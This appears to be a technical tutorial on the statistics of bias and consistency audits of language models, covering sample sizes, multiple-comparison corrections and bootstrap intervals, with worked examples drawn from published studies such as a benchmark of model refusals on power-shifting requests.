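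Part of the explanation is that changes within each model largely cancelled out. On average, a model's rate of harsh verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas moved up or down by only 3.5 points. Had each change been equally likely to go either way, that average would have been about 1.2 points, so at least some models' changes favored one direction. As Li and colleagues point out, the direction differed between models, which the average across models hid. The language of the reasoning had a different effect, with models judging more leniently when they reasoned in Chinese.

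Some flips would also occur without any change to the item. In the earlier invented audit with a prediction variance of 0.0456, two identical copies of a dispute would receive different verdicts about 9% of the time (2 × 0.0456). Li and colleagues collected one answer per condition at temperature 0, which reduces this noise but does not always eliminate it. An auditor who reports a flip rate should send the unchanged item twice and report how often those verdicts differ.

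### Absolute bias and chance

When some models favour men and others favour women, averaging the signed direction can give zero even if every model is biased. The obvious alternative is to average absolute values, but those are positive by chance. Sixty tosses of a fair coin rarely split exactly 30 to 30. For an unbiased model with an even number *m* of discordant pairs, the expected absolute direction is

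C(*m*, *m*/2)/2ᵐ ≈ √(2/(π*m*))

where C(*m*, *m*/2) is the number of ways to choose half the pairs.

| Discordant pairs | Expected absolute direction with no bias |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 0.10 |
| 240 | 0.05 |

If 24 unbiased models each had 60 discordant pairs, their average absolute direction would be about 0.10, more than six standard errors above zero. An auditor who tested this average against zero would wrongly conclude that models in general are biased. The table also shows why ranking models by their raw values would be misleading. A model that rarely changes its verdict has few discordant pairs, so it tends to look more one-sided than a model that changes often.

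The remedy is to subtract the value expected for each model if it were unbiased before averaging. The excess is zero on average if no model is biased, so a positive result is evidence that some models are. But the excess is a poor measure of the size of the bias. With 60 discordant pairs, the absolute value for a model whose true direction is 0.33 will average about 0.33, and subtracting 0.10 leaves only 0.23.

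### How many pairs or items a comparison needs

For a matched comparison, let δ be the gap to detect and ψ the expected share of discordant pairs. McNemar's test has a standard error of √(ψ/*n*) if there is no gap and √((ψ − δ²)/*n*) if the gap is δ. For 80% power, δ has to exceed 1.96 of the former by 0.842 of the latter, which gives

*n* = (1.96√ψ + 0.842√(ψ − δ²))²/δ²

With ψ = 0.12 and δ = 0.04, as in the invented comparison, the auditor needs about 587 pairs. The 500 pairs in the example gave a power of about 73%, so the auditor had about a 27% chance of missing a gap of that size.

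For separate groups of equal size, the number needed in each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/δ²

For rates of 24% and 20%, the unmatched design needs about 1,680 items per group, or 3,360 answers in total. The matched design needs 1,174 answers. It reduces the writing even more, because it needs only 587 disputes, each used in two versions, instead of 3,360 separate ones.

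Pairing reduces the required sample size more when the verdicts on the two versions agree more often. Detecting a gap of 4 percentage points would take 292 pairs if 6% of pairs were discordant and 979 if 20% were. At 34%, the verdicts on the two versions would be unrelated, and pairing would save only the work of writing new disputes. A pilot can estimate the share of discordant pairs, and repeated answers can reduce it if much of the disagreement is prediction noise.

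Some comparisons allow no matching. An auditor may want to know whether real users from one region get worse answers than those from another, and the users bring whatever questions they have. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for groups of unequal size. If *w* is the share of items from group 1, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of a single score in each group, and *t* is the largest gap the auditor would tolerate, the total number of items is

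*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [σ₁²/*w* + σ₂²/(1 − *w*)]/(δ − *t*)²

With equal groups and no tolerated gap, this gives the same 3,360 items as before. If only 10% of the disputes come from women and the auditor takes them as they arrive, the total rises to about 8,840, because the estimate for women uses only 884 disputes. Sampling the groups separately avoids this increase.

The best allocation gives each group a share in proportion to its standard deviation:

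*w* = σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂)

For rates of 24% and 20%, the most efficient split puts 52% of the items in the group with the higher rate and 48% in the other, and the saving over equal groups is negligible. An unequal split helps more when the rates differ greatly. Suppose an auditor expects rates of 20% and 2% and wants to show that the gap exceeds a tolerated 10 points. Equal groups require 441 items in total. Putting 74% of the items in the group with the higher rate reduces this to 358.

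Showing that a true gap of 4 points exceeds a tolerance of 2 points takes four times as many items as showing that it exceeds zero. The formula slightly overestimates the number needed here, because it uses the two-sided multiplier of 1.96 for a claim about one direction.

The variance also depends on which items the rate includes. If an auditor samples disputes of every kind and the evidence goes against the asker in only half of them, a bias rate based on that half needs twice the sample. In Singh and colleagues' income-prediction example, comparing how often the model predicted a high income for actual high earners took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing how often it did so for everyone.

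All these calculations use fairness as the null hypothesis. Singh and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants to demonstrate fairness might reverse the test. The whole interval for the gap must then lie within the tolerated range. With a tolerance of 5 points, the invented comparison would fail because its interval reaches 7.

### Many comparisons at once

Audits usually involve more than one comparison. Ten groups form 45 pairs, and even ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Statisticians control this risk in two ways. Family-wise methods limit the probability of any false alarm in a set of tests (a family). False-discovery methods limit the expected share of false alarms among the results the auditor declares real.

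The Bonferroni method is the simplest family-wise correction. It divides 0.05 by the number of tests, *m*, and applies that limit to every p-value. Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni's. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false-discovery rate. It uses the same ordering to find the highest rank *k* at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and treats that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

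Suppose the auditor makes ten comparisons, including gender, age, job and nationality. The table shows the six smallest p-values, which are invented.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 |
| 3 (gender) | 0.0099 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 |
| 4 | 0.0120 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 |
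| 5 | 0.0210 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
| 6 | 0.0900 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 |

One result is significant under the Bonferroni correction, two under Holm and five under Benjamini-Hochberg. Many papers report Benjamini-Hochberg results as *q*-values. A result's *q*-value is the lowest false-discovery rate at which it would still be significant. For gender, *q* is 0.03.

The choice between controlling the family-wise error rate and the false-discovery rate depends on how much harm a false positive would do. Family-wise control is appropriate if the auditor will publicly accuse a developer based on any single result. If the results only decide which biases to study further, a few false leads do little harm, and controlling the false-discovery rate detects more real biases.

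Confidence intervals also need to be wider when there are several comparisons. The Šidák method gives each of *m* intervals a confidence level of 0.95^(1/*m*), so that if the intervals were independent, they would have a 95% chance of all containing their true values. For ten comparisons, each level is 99.5%, and the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.80. The Bonett-Price interval for the gender gap then widens to −0.4 to 8.3 points, which includes zero. An auditor who plans for ten such intervals would need about 990 pairs rather than 587.

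Arawjo compared methods for making confidence intervals hold simultaneously for 3 to 20 groups. In simulations of yes/no data with real differences between groups, the Šidák-adjusted Bonett-Price intervals were all correct in 98% of studies on average and 93% in the worst setting. With a method that bootstraps the comparisons jointly, all intervals were correct in 96% of studies on average but only 48% in the worst setting. Another bootstrap method, max-T, averaged 86% and fell as low as 3%.

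For p-values, Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf procedure for tests with at least 30 items. It resamples the items to estimate how strongly the comparisons are correlated, because every model or group is tested on the same items. With fewer than 30 items, or if any group has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome, Arawjo prefers Shaffer's procedure. This refines Holm's method by ruling out combinations of hypotheses that cannot all be true. If groups A and B differ, for example, C cannot equal both of them, so fewer of the remaining hypotheses can be true. The rarer outcome in a bias audit is usually the biased answer, so Shaffer's procedure will often be the right choice.

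The corrections differed modestly in power. On simulated yes/no data, the chance of correctly separating the best group from all the others was 21% with Bonferroni, 23% with Shaffer or Romano-Wolf, and 26% with Benjamini-Hochberg. Running fewer tests can help more than using a better correction. With ten groups, comparing each group with one reference group takes nine tests, while comparing every pair takes 45.

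### From WinoBias to PowerBench

Bias studies have often had too few items for comparisons like these. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, argued that the datasets of the time could establish only the most extreme biases. In the paper's example, a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to is 5% more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. Calling it biased with 95% confidence would have required a dataset 3.8 times the size of WinoBias, the largest then available.

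Part of that shortfall came from Ethayarajh's use of Bernstein bounds, which don't rely on a normal approximation but give wider intervals. At 95% confidence, they need at least 1.9 times as many items as the usual formula to reach the same width. Even with the usual formula, WinoBias would probably have been too small by a factor of up to two.

Since then, language models have made it easier to write items, produce matched versions and grade the answers. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, October 2026) includes 495,936 responses from 24 models, but only 192 distinct requests of each type. If 12% of pairs are discordant, a test of one model with 192 pairs has 80% power only for gaps of about 7 percentage points or more. Datasets are now large enough for comparisons across many models, but still too small to reliably detect small biases in a single model.

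The benchmark measures whether models refuse to help people gain power or take it from others. It has three types of request that shift power:

- *Self-empowerment*: the user gains power and nobody loses any.
- *Disempowerment*: somebody else loses power and the user gains none.
- *Power grabbing*: the user gains power by taking it from somebody else.

In one power-grabbing request, a new graduate wants to become the official with sole power to decide an archive's licensing terms, replacing a vote of all its contributors. None of the requests specifies a method, so a model cannot be refusing because the means are illegal or harmful. Another 192 requests serve as controls. They shift no power, but a model might still refuse them because they ask for things like dark fiction or a one-sided political argument.

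Martorell and colleagues balanced the requests across eight areas of life, eight kinds of power, the user's existing status and the size of the affected party. They then made three sets of matched versions. In the first, they changed the nationalities of the user and the affected party, using nine pairs of countries, each in both directions. In the second, they presented the user as an AI agent and left out requests about health. In the third, they translated every request into seven other languages.

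Half of the models came from US developers and half from Chinese ones. Each answered every version once with reasoning switched off, and another model graded the answers. With only one answer per version, more pairs are discordant by chance, in either direction, which would make a bias harder to detect but would not create one.

### How PowerBench measures bias

The analysis uses both the signed direction of disagreement and its absolute value minus the value expected by chance. For each, Martorell and colleagues calculate one number per model and test the average with a t test across models. They also fit a model of the odds of refusal, where odds are the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing. For nationality it has the form

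log odds = *a* + *β* × side + pairing + request + model + (model's own slope) × side

The variable "side" is +½ if the party losing out is on the US side and −½ if it is on the Chinese side. The pairing, request and model terms allow refusal rates to differ between country pairings, requests and models. The last term allows the effect of nationality to differ between models. The odds ratio between the two directions is e^*β*, and a value of 1 means no difference.

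To check the chance correction, Martorell and colleagues ran the same comparison on pairs of neutral countries. Which country counted as A or B was arbitrary and varied from request to request, so neither could be consistently favored. The average excess was −0.004 (interval −0.04 to 0.04), as expected if the correction works. This does not show that models treat neutral countries equally, because any preferences among them would cancel out in the average.

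In the comparison between the US and Chinese sides, the excess was 0.14 (interval 0.09 to 0.19) on requests that shift power, with no detectable excess on control requests. Models therefore respond to nationality when power is at stake, but the effect on refusal rates is small. The average refusal rate differed by at most 1.7 points between directions across the pooled comparisons.

The table gives the main results for three questions. An odds ratio below 1 in the third column means models refuse less often when the US is the affected party than when the user is American.

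| Type of request | Average refusal rate | Odds ratio, US as affected party rather than user | Odds ratio, AI agent rather than human user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | 3.1% | 1.15 | 2.01 |
| Disempowerment | 14.5% | 0.79 | 2.24 |
| Power grabbing | 23.6% | 0.84 | 2.13 |
| Control | 20.3% | No detectable difference | 1.43 |

All 24 models refused power grabbing most often and self-empowerment least often among the three power-shifting types. On average, the refusal rate for power grabs was 6.0 points higher than the rates for the other two types added together, which suggests that models object to more than the gain and the loss of power considered separately. Models refused 41.3% of power grabs when a whole society would lose power and 13.8% when an individual would.

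Models were more willing to help others take power from the US than to help Americans take it from others, but they favoured American users when nobody would lose. They showed no net bias for or against China, although they resisted Chinese users who wanted to take power from China's allies or from neutral countries. The developer's country made no detectable difference to any of these biases.

Each comparison reverses the nationalities of both parties, so Martorell and colleagues also estimated the effect of each party's nationality separately. The bias against the US came mostly from models giving American targets the least protection. The wider US–China comparison is harder to interpret because the countries aligned with China are on average poorer, less democratic and more often under sanctions, and a model might be responding to any of these differences.

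Generalizing the results to new requests and new models also needs care. The formula allows the effect of nationality to vary by model but not by request. If a few requests provoke the bias in most models, the intervals will be too narrow for a wider population of requests. A separate analysis, which avoids this problem by resampling whole requests, found odds ratios of 0.84 for disempowerment and 0.90 for power grabbing when the US side rather than the Chinese side would lose power, both significant. However, it holds the 24 models fixed and weights them by use, with 40% of the weight on GPT-5.6 Luna. The t tests treat the 24 models as independent, though they come from only 16 developers.

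The bias against AI agents was much larger than the nationality biases. When a verdict on a power-shifting request changed because the user was an agent instead of a human, it changed toward refusal 71% to 76% of the time (a direction of disagreement between 0.42 and 0.53). The direction for control requests was 0.19, so part of the effect is that models refuse agents more often in general. For power grabs, the bias was stronger when the victim was an individual (0.61) than when it was a society (0.28), because models already refused many human users when the victim was a society.

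Martorell and colleagues correct for multiple comparisons with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, usually within small families such as the four request types. This is reasonable for each question, but it does not control errors across the whole paper. A family with no real effects has up to a 5% chance of producing a false finding, so 20 such families would produce about one. The agent results, with *q* below 0.001 for all four request types in the odds model, are much less vulnerable to this problem than a nationality result such as the self-empowerment ratio of 1.15, with *q* = 0.014.

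### More than two versions

With eight languages, disagreement has no single direction, so the natural measure is the range between the model's highest and lowest refusal rates across languages. This range too is positive by chance, because the rates would vary somewhat even if language had no effect. To estimate the range expected by chance, Martorell and colleagues randomly reassigned the model's eight verdicts on each request to the eight languages, recalculated the range, and repeated this thousands of times. Shuffling preserves how often the model refuses each request but breaks any link with language.

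The comparison covers 22 models and excludes two whose Swahili answers were unusable. The odds ratio between the most and least refused languages was 1.99 times its chance value for disempowerment, 1.70 times for power grabbing and 1.48 times for self-empowerment. It was 1.65 times its chance value for the control requests, so language bias is not specific to requests about power.

Averaged over models, the refusal rates for the eight languages nevertheless differed by at most 5 points for any type of request. Rankings of the languages by refusal rate barely agreed between any two models, with average correlations between −0.01 and 0.13. A user who switches languages may therefore be treated noticeably differently by the same model, in a direction that the average over models would not predict.

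## Bootstrapping consistency metrics

A consistency metric, such as the range of refusal rates across languages, measures how far a model's answers to the same or equivalent questions agree. Consistency metrics need confidence intervals, as bias rates do, but most of the formulas for rates don't apply directly because agreement is a property of several answers together. Auditors usually bootstrap the interval instead, and whether it is right depends mainly on what they resample.

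### The main metrics

Suppose the auditor gives the model each of the 200 invented disputes five times. The model sides with the asker in 120 of the 1,000 answers, so the bias rate is still 12%.

| Answers siding with the asker, out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of disputes | 154 | 17 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

**Pairwise agreement** is the probability that two different answers to the same item match. If an item has *K* answers and *x*ᵥ of them give verdict *v*, its agreement is

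*A* = Σ *x*ᵥ(*x*ᵥ − 1)/(*K*(*K* − 1))

With five answers, a unanimous item scores 1, a 4–1 split scores 0.6 and a 3–2 split scores 0.4. The average over the 200 disputes is 0.909.

**The share of items answered identically every time** is 161/200, or 80.5%, with five repeats. It falls as the auditor adds repeats, even if the model stays the same, because each new answer may differ from the earlier ones. Picking three of the five answers at random would give 86.4%, and two would give 90.9%. The 91.4% that Klem and Peters found with three repeats is therefore not comparable with a figure from five.

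To calculate the **flip rate under paraphrase**, the auditor applies the agreement formula to different wordings instead of repeats and subtracts the result from 1. As with matched versions, the auditor should report it next to the disagreement between responses to identical prompts, which is 9.1% here.

**Answer entropy** measures how widely the answers to an item are spread over the possible verdicts. If *q*ᵥ is the share of answers giving verdict *v*, the entropy is −Σ *q*ᵥ log₂ *q*ᵥ. It is 0 when all answers match and 1 bit when they split evenly between two verdicts. The average in the invented data is 0.16 bits. Entropy is most useful when there are many possible verdicts, but estimates from few repeats are too low on average. For example, an item with a 50% chance of each of two verdicts has a true entropy of 1 bit, but the average estimate from five answers is 0.83 bits.

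**Chance-corrected agreement** allows for the matches that would occur if verdicts had nothing to do with the item. Fleiss' kappa is

κ = (*A* − *A*ₑ)/(1 − *A*ₑ), where *A*ₑ = Σ *p*ᵥ²

and *p*ᵥ is the share of all answers that give verdict *v*. In the invented audit, *A*ₑ is 0.12² + 0.88² = 0.789, so kappa is 0.57. A model with a 12% chance of siding with the asker on every dispute would have 79% agreement and a kappa of about zero. For yes/no verdicts, kappa estimates the intraclass correlation of repeated answers, which explains why it matches the 0.57 calculated earlier from the two kinds of noise.

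Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ. *D*ₒ is the average disagreement within items, weighted by the number of answers to each, and *D*ₑ is the probability that two answers drawn at random without replacement from the whole data set disagree. Alpha is also 0.57 here. Unlike kappa, it accepts items with missing answers. It can also treat close answers on a numerical scale as partial agreement.

### Consistent answers can be biased

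A model that always sides with the asker has perfect agreement, zero entropy and a bias rate of 100%. Agreement is also the same for a dispute with a 10% chance of a biased answer as for one with a 90% chance, because two answers to either dispute match 82% of the time. An auditor should therefore report both consistency and the bias rate.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well consistency predicts correctness. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computing course each collected sets of 50 answers to the same question from models in the older GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, 77% of GPT-4.1's answer sets were consistent, meaning at least 80% of the answers matched. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those consistent sets. On the same questions, only 62% of GPT-4.1 mini's sets were consistent, but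 the majority answer was wrong in only 36% of them.

In a smaller test with ten answers per question, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of questions and was wrong on 36% of them. Agreement between different models was not a much more reliable sign of a correct answer. On the 15 questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times, about twice as often as expected by chance.

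Some of this consistency came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer in every order on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini did so on 35%. An audit that repeats an identical prompt can't detect this effect, because the same answer is always in the preferred position.

### Resampling whole items

Five answers to a dispute form ten pairs, so the 200 disputes in the invented audit give 2,000 pairs. The correct standard error for pairwise agreement is 1.3 percentage points, calculated from the variation between disputes. Treating the pairs as independent would give 0.6 points, which is too small because pairs from the same dispute share answers. For example, changing one answer in a unanimous set of five makes four pairs disagree.

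Pairwise agreement is at least an average of item scores. Kappa is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both depend on the whole data set, and the range across wordings depends on two extreme values. The bootstrap handles all of these in the same way:

1. Draw *n* items at random from the *n* in the test set, with replacement, and keep all the answers to each item together.
2. Treat an item drawn twice as two separate items.
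3. Recompute the entire metric, including the expected agreement if the metric is kappa.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the limits of a 95% interval.

For the invented audit, the interval for pairwise agreement is about 88.3% to 93.5%. The standard error of kappa is about 0.055, which puts its interval at roughly 0.46 to 0.68. More than half of kappa's variance comes from the seven disputes in which all five answers were biased, so the estimate of kappa depends heavily on how many such disputes the auditor happened to collect.

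On its engineering blog, the job site Indeed compared several ways of resampling repeated answers. It simulated 2,000 studies of a four-label classifier with 70% accuracy, each with 200 inputs and five runs per input. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for accuracy and for Cohen's kappa, which here measures chance-corrected agreement between the classifier's labels and the correct ones.

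| What each resample contains | Coverage, accuracy | Width, accuracy | Coverage, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole inputs with all five runs | 95.2% | 5.9 points | 94.3% |
| Inputs, then five runs redrawn within each | 98.9% | 7.8 points | 98.7% |
| Inputs, then one run from each | 100% | 12.7 points | 100% |
| Inputs, with the most common label of the five runs | 0% | 8.9 points | 0% |

Redrawing runs adds noise that the original estimate doesn't have. Taking the most common label also fails, because a majority vote is more accurate than a single run, so the interval is for a different quantity. Runs on the same input were almost unrelated in this simulation, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.025, which exaggerates the differences in interval width. Those differences would be smaller for verdicts as repeatable as those in the invented audit.

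### Drawing the same answer twice

Redrawing repeats within an item only widened the intervals for accuracy. For agreement *between* repeats, it also moves the interval to the wrong place.

Suppose the auditor draws *K* answers with replacement from the *K* answers to one item. Any two answers in the new set have a 1/*K* chance of being copies of the same original, in which case they always agree. Otherwise they are two different originals, which agree with probability *A*. The expected agreement in the resample is therefore

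1/*K* + (1 − 1/*K*)*A*

With five repeats, an agreement of 0.80 becomes 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.84. In the invented audit, 90.9% becomes 92.7%, and the interval shifts from 88.3%–93.5% to about 90.2%–95.2%. Adding items does not reduce this error. With 2,000 disputes and the same pattern of answers, the faulty interval would run from about 91.9% to 93.5%, which excludes the audit's own estimate of 90.9%. Adding repeats reduces the error, but even with 20 repeats an agreement of 0.80 becomes 0.81.

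The same error can occur when the auditor resamples whole items. If the software groups answers by item number, it merges two copies of a dispute into one dispute with ten answers, two of each original answer. The measured agreement for that dispute is then 1/9 + (8/9)*A*. Giving each copy a new item number prevents this.

Some published formulas count each answer as agreeing with itself even before any resampling. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines the outcome consistency of a task as (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeed. This equals twice the agreement rate minus 1, with self-matches included in the agreement rate. With five runs and a true agreement of 0.80, the score averages 0.68, whereas an unbiased version would average 0.60. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.20 instead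 of 0. The auditor can correct a score *C* from *K* runs by calculating 1 − (1 − *C*)*K*/(*K* − 1).

The inflation does not affect the ranking of models in that study, because every task had five runs and so the same linear correction applies to every model. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Outcome consistency was low throughout, even though they set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The error bars extend one standard error either way, which gives about 68% confidence. Bars for 95% confidence would be about twice as long, and slightly more than twice as long for the 26 customer service tasks.

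### BCa and studentized intervals

The percentile interval can be off-centre if the metric is biased or its distribution is skewed. Two refinements correct for this, and both still resample whole items.

The **BCa interval** (bias-corrected and accelerated), which Bradley Efron introduced in 1987, keeps the resampled values but reads off different percentiles. It needs two numbers. The bias correction *z*₀ is the point on the standard normal curve below which the same share of the curve lies as the share of resampled values below the original estimate. The acceleration *a* measures skewness. To find it, the auditor recomputes the metric with each item left out in turn. If *d*ᵢ is the average of these values minus the value without item *i*, then

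*a* = Σ *d*ᵢ³/(6(Σ *d*ᵢ²)^1.5)

With Φ as the share of the standard normal curve below a given point, the lower and upper limits are at the percentiles

Φ(*z*₀ + (*z*₀ − 1.96)/(1 − *a*(*z*₀ − 1.96))) and Φ(*z*₀ + (*z*₀ + 1.96)/(1 − *a*(*z*₀ + 1.96)))

If both corrections are zero, the interval uses the usual 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. For kappa in the invented audit, *a* is about 0.02. If *z*₀ were zero, the interval would change only slightly, to the 3.0th and 97.9th percentiles. Indeed also found a small change with 200 inputs and five runs, where BCa raised the coverage of the interval for Cohen's kappa from 94.3% to 94.8%. BCa estimates its corrections from the same data as the metric, so they are least reliable in small, skewed samples, where they matter most.

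The **studentized interval** resamples a t statistic. For each resample, the auditor calculates the metric θ\*, its standard error SE\*, and

*t*\* = (θ\* − θ̂)/SE\*

where θ̂ is the original estimate. The limits are θ̂ − *t*₉₇.₅ × SE and θ̂ − *t*₂.₅ × SE, using the percentiles of *t*\* and the standard error of the original data. This corrects for resamples whose standard errors are too small, but it requires a standard error for every resample. If no formula exists, the auditor has to run a second bootstrap inside the first. The method works poorly when most items are unanimous, because SE\* is then close to zero in some resamples and *t*\* becomes enormous. Its limits can also fall outside the possible range of the metric. BCa is usually the more practical choice for kappa.

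### Choosing what to resample

A resample should differ from the original data in the way a new study would. If the new study would use new items, the auditor redraws items. If it would use new stories with several variants of each, the auditor redraws whole stories, with all their variants and repeats, to account for the design effect. If two models or two wordings share items, the auditor keeps each item's answers from both together, as in a matched comparison.

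*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) used this paired approach. It tested small open-weight models on the same 500 examples from each of five benchmarks, using five prompt variants. For five of the models, it compared accuracy with the instruction next to the text and with the instruction further away. On two short-text classification tests, moving the instruction away from the text lowered accuracy for all five models, by 6 to 47 percentage points, and all ten intervals excluded zero. On two reasoning benchmarks, the changes ranged from a 6-point loss to a 4-point gain.

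Choosing which unit to resample is harder when the data are grouped in two overlapping ways. In Ding's study, each participant tested many questions, and an average of 2.5 participants tested each question with a given model and prompt type. The main intervals come from resampling participants and then questions within each participant, and a second set comes from resampling only questions. For GPT-4.1 mini on competition mathematics, the correlation between consistency and a correct majority answer was 0.59. The first method gave an interval of 0.37 to 0.75, about three times as wide as the second method's 0.53 to 0.65. Neither method fully accounts for new participants and new questions at the same time.

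### Resampling items and wordings together

Bias audits have the same problem when the auditor puts every item to the model in every wording and wants the result to apply to new items and new wordings. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied a method for tables of this kind, such as film ratings arranged by customer and film. With *R* items as rows and *C* wordings as columns, the steps are:

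1. Draw *R* rows with replacement.
2. Separately, draw *C* columns with replacement.
3. Build a new table from the answers where the chosen rows and columns meet.
4. Recompute the metric, and repeat.

The number of times an answer appears in the new table is the number of times its row was drawn multiplied by the number of times its column was drawn. In a worked example in *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018), a row drawn twice and a column drawn three times produce six copies. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the approach to more than two groupings, which would suit an audit that crosses items, wordings and languages.

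To see why both draws are necessary, suppose each score is the overall rate plus an effect of the item, an effect of the wording and a remainder, with variances σ_A², σ_B² and σ_E². The variance of the average over a complete table is

σ_A²/*R* + σ_B²/*C* + σ_E²/(*RC*)

This example uses 200 invented disputes, each written in ten wordings, with one answer to each combination of dispute and wording. As in the earlier examples, the item variance is 0.060, the remaining variance is 0.0456 and the standard deviation between wordings is 3 points.

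| Method | Standard error of the bias rate |
|---|---|
| Correct value for new items and new wordings | 2.0 points |
| Redraw the 2,000 answers individually | 0.7 points |
| Redraw disputes, keeping all ten wordings | 1.8 points |
| Redraw disputes and wordings | 2.1 points |

The pigeonhole bootstrap slightly overstates the uncertainty because it counts the remaining variance about three times. Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap is exact for such data, but Owen showed that the excess stays small in most large tables, even with many missing cells and unequal variances. If a product will always use the same ten wordings, it is correct to redraw only the disputes.

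Resampling wordings with replacement lowers the flip rate, because a wording drawn twice is compared with itself and the duplicate answers never differ. With five wordings, this affects one pair in five on average, so a true flip rate of 10% averages 8% across the resamples. The auditor can avoid this by counting only pairs that come from different original wordings.

### Paraphrases and product recommendations

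Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, studied answers that are lists instead of single verdicts. They asked GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with web search, to recommend products such as customer-management software. They compared pairs of lists using the Jaccard index, the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

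| Comparison | Average Jaccard index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, same model and setting | 0.50 to 0.61, depending on the model and setting | Not given |
| Same prompt, different company's model | 0.33 | Not given |
| Reworded prompt with the same meaning | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Prompt with an added constraint, such as a region | 0.14 | 0.10 to 0.18 |

Wording changes that kept the meaning, such as replacing "best" with "top", altered the lists about as much as switching to another company's model. Setting the models to reason for longer made little difference.

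The study contains thousands of pairs of lists, but pairs within a group of related prompts are not independent, so Jack and colleagues appropriately resampled the groups. The comparison with identical prompts is weaker because it comes from a separate set of 50 prompts, and part of the gap could reflect different products or questions. Jack and colleagues also report no interval for the gap, which could be calculated by running both tests on the same base prompts and resampling those prompts. Still, the gap is so large that differences between the prompt sets are unlikely to explain all of it.

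### Conditional metrics and ranges

Some metrics, such as the share of consistently answered disputes in which the verdict is biased, apply only to items that meet a condition. The number of items that meet the condition changes from one resample to the next, so the auditor has to recompute both the numerator and the denominator for each resample.

Suppose 100 of 200 disputes draw identical answers every time, and 90 of those 100 are biased. The conditional rate is 90%, with a standard error of 3.0 points. Bootstrapping the two counts separately and then dividing would give a standard error of about 9.5 points, because it removes the correlation between them: a resample with more consistent disputes usually also has more biased ones. It would also produce some rates above 100%.

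In *World Models in Words*, Bourigault (2026) recomputed both counts in every resample. Seven models that accept images had to solve physics problems and describe the physical events behind each answer. Among correct answers, the share with a physically invalid description ranged from 18% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 42% for a small open model. The procedure is right, but the reported precision is doubtful. Bourigault reports that every 95% interval stays within 2.5 points of its estimate, with 194 to 244 examples per model and condition. For Claude Opus 4.7's 76% accuracy on 194 examples, the usual formula gives a margin of 6 points, and the margin for the 18% should be similar.

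Like the range across languages, the range between a model's best and worst wording can be positive by chance even if wording has no effect. If a model's true accuracy were 90% in each of four wordings, and its errors in different wordings were unrelated, 500 examples would give an average range of about 2.8 points. Resampling adds more noise, so the resampled ranges tend to be even larger. An interval that excludes zero is therefore not evidence that wording matters. Randomly shuffling each item's answers among the wordings, as Martorell and colleagues did with languages, can test whether it does.

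Large ranges are much less affected. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared four wordings on a test of sentiment in film reviews and found a range of 8.4 points for Phi-4-mini (interval 5.0 to 12.0) and 50.0 points for Mistral-7B (44.8 to 54.6). These intervals account only for uncertainty about the examples, and other wordings might give a wider range.

They also found no reliable link between a model's size and its range, with correlations from −0.24 to 0.47 across the five benchmarks. The sample size for this test is the number of models, which was only ten, even though each range is based on thousands of answers. A rank correlation between ten pairs of values has to exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship.

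### Near-perfect consistency and small samples

If each of the 200 disputes gets five identical answers, every resample shows perfect agreement and the interval has zero width, as it does when the observed bias rate is zero. BCa and studentized intervals can't fix this because the data contain no variation. The auditor can instead use the exact bound for zero events. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1.5% of such disputes would produce any disagreement in five answers. A dispute with disagreement has a pairwise agreement of at least 0.4, so the average agreement is at least 1 − 0.015 × 0.6, or 0.991.

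Kappa is undefined when every answer is the same, because its numerator and denominator are both zero. This can happen in resamples even if it does not happen in the data. If only three of 200 disputes draw a biased answer, about 5% of resamples will contain none of them. If software silently drops those resamples, the resulting interval applies only to audits with at least one biased answer. An auditor should report how many resamples failed and, if there were more than a few, rely on the bias rate and raw agreement instead.

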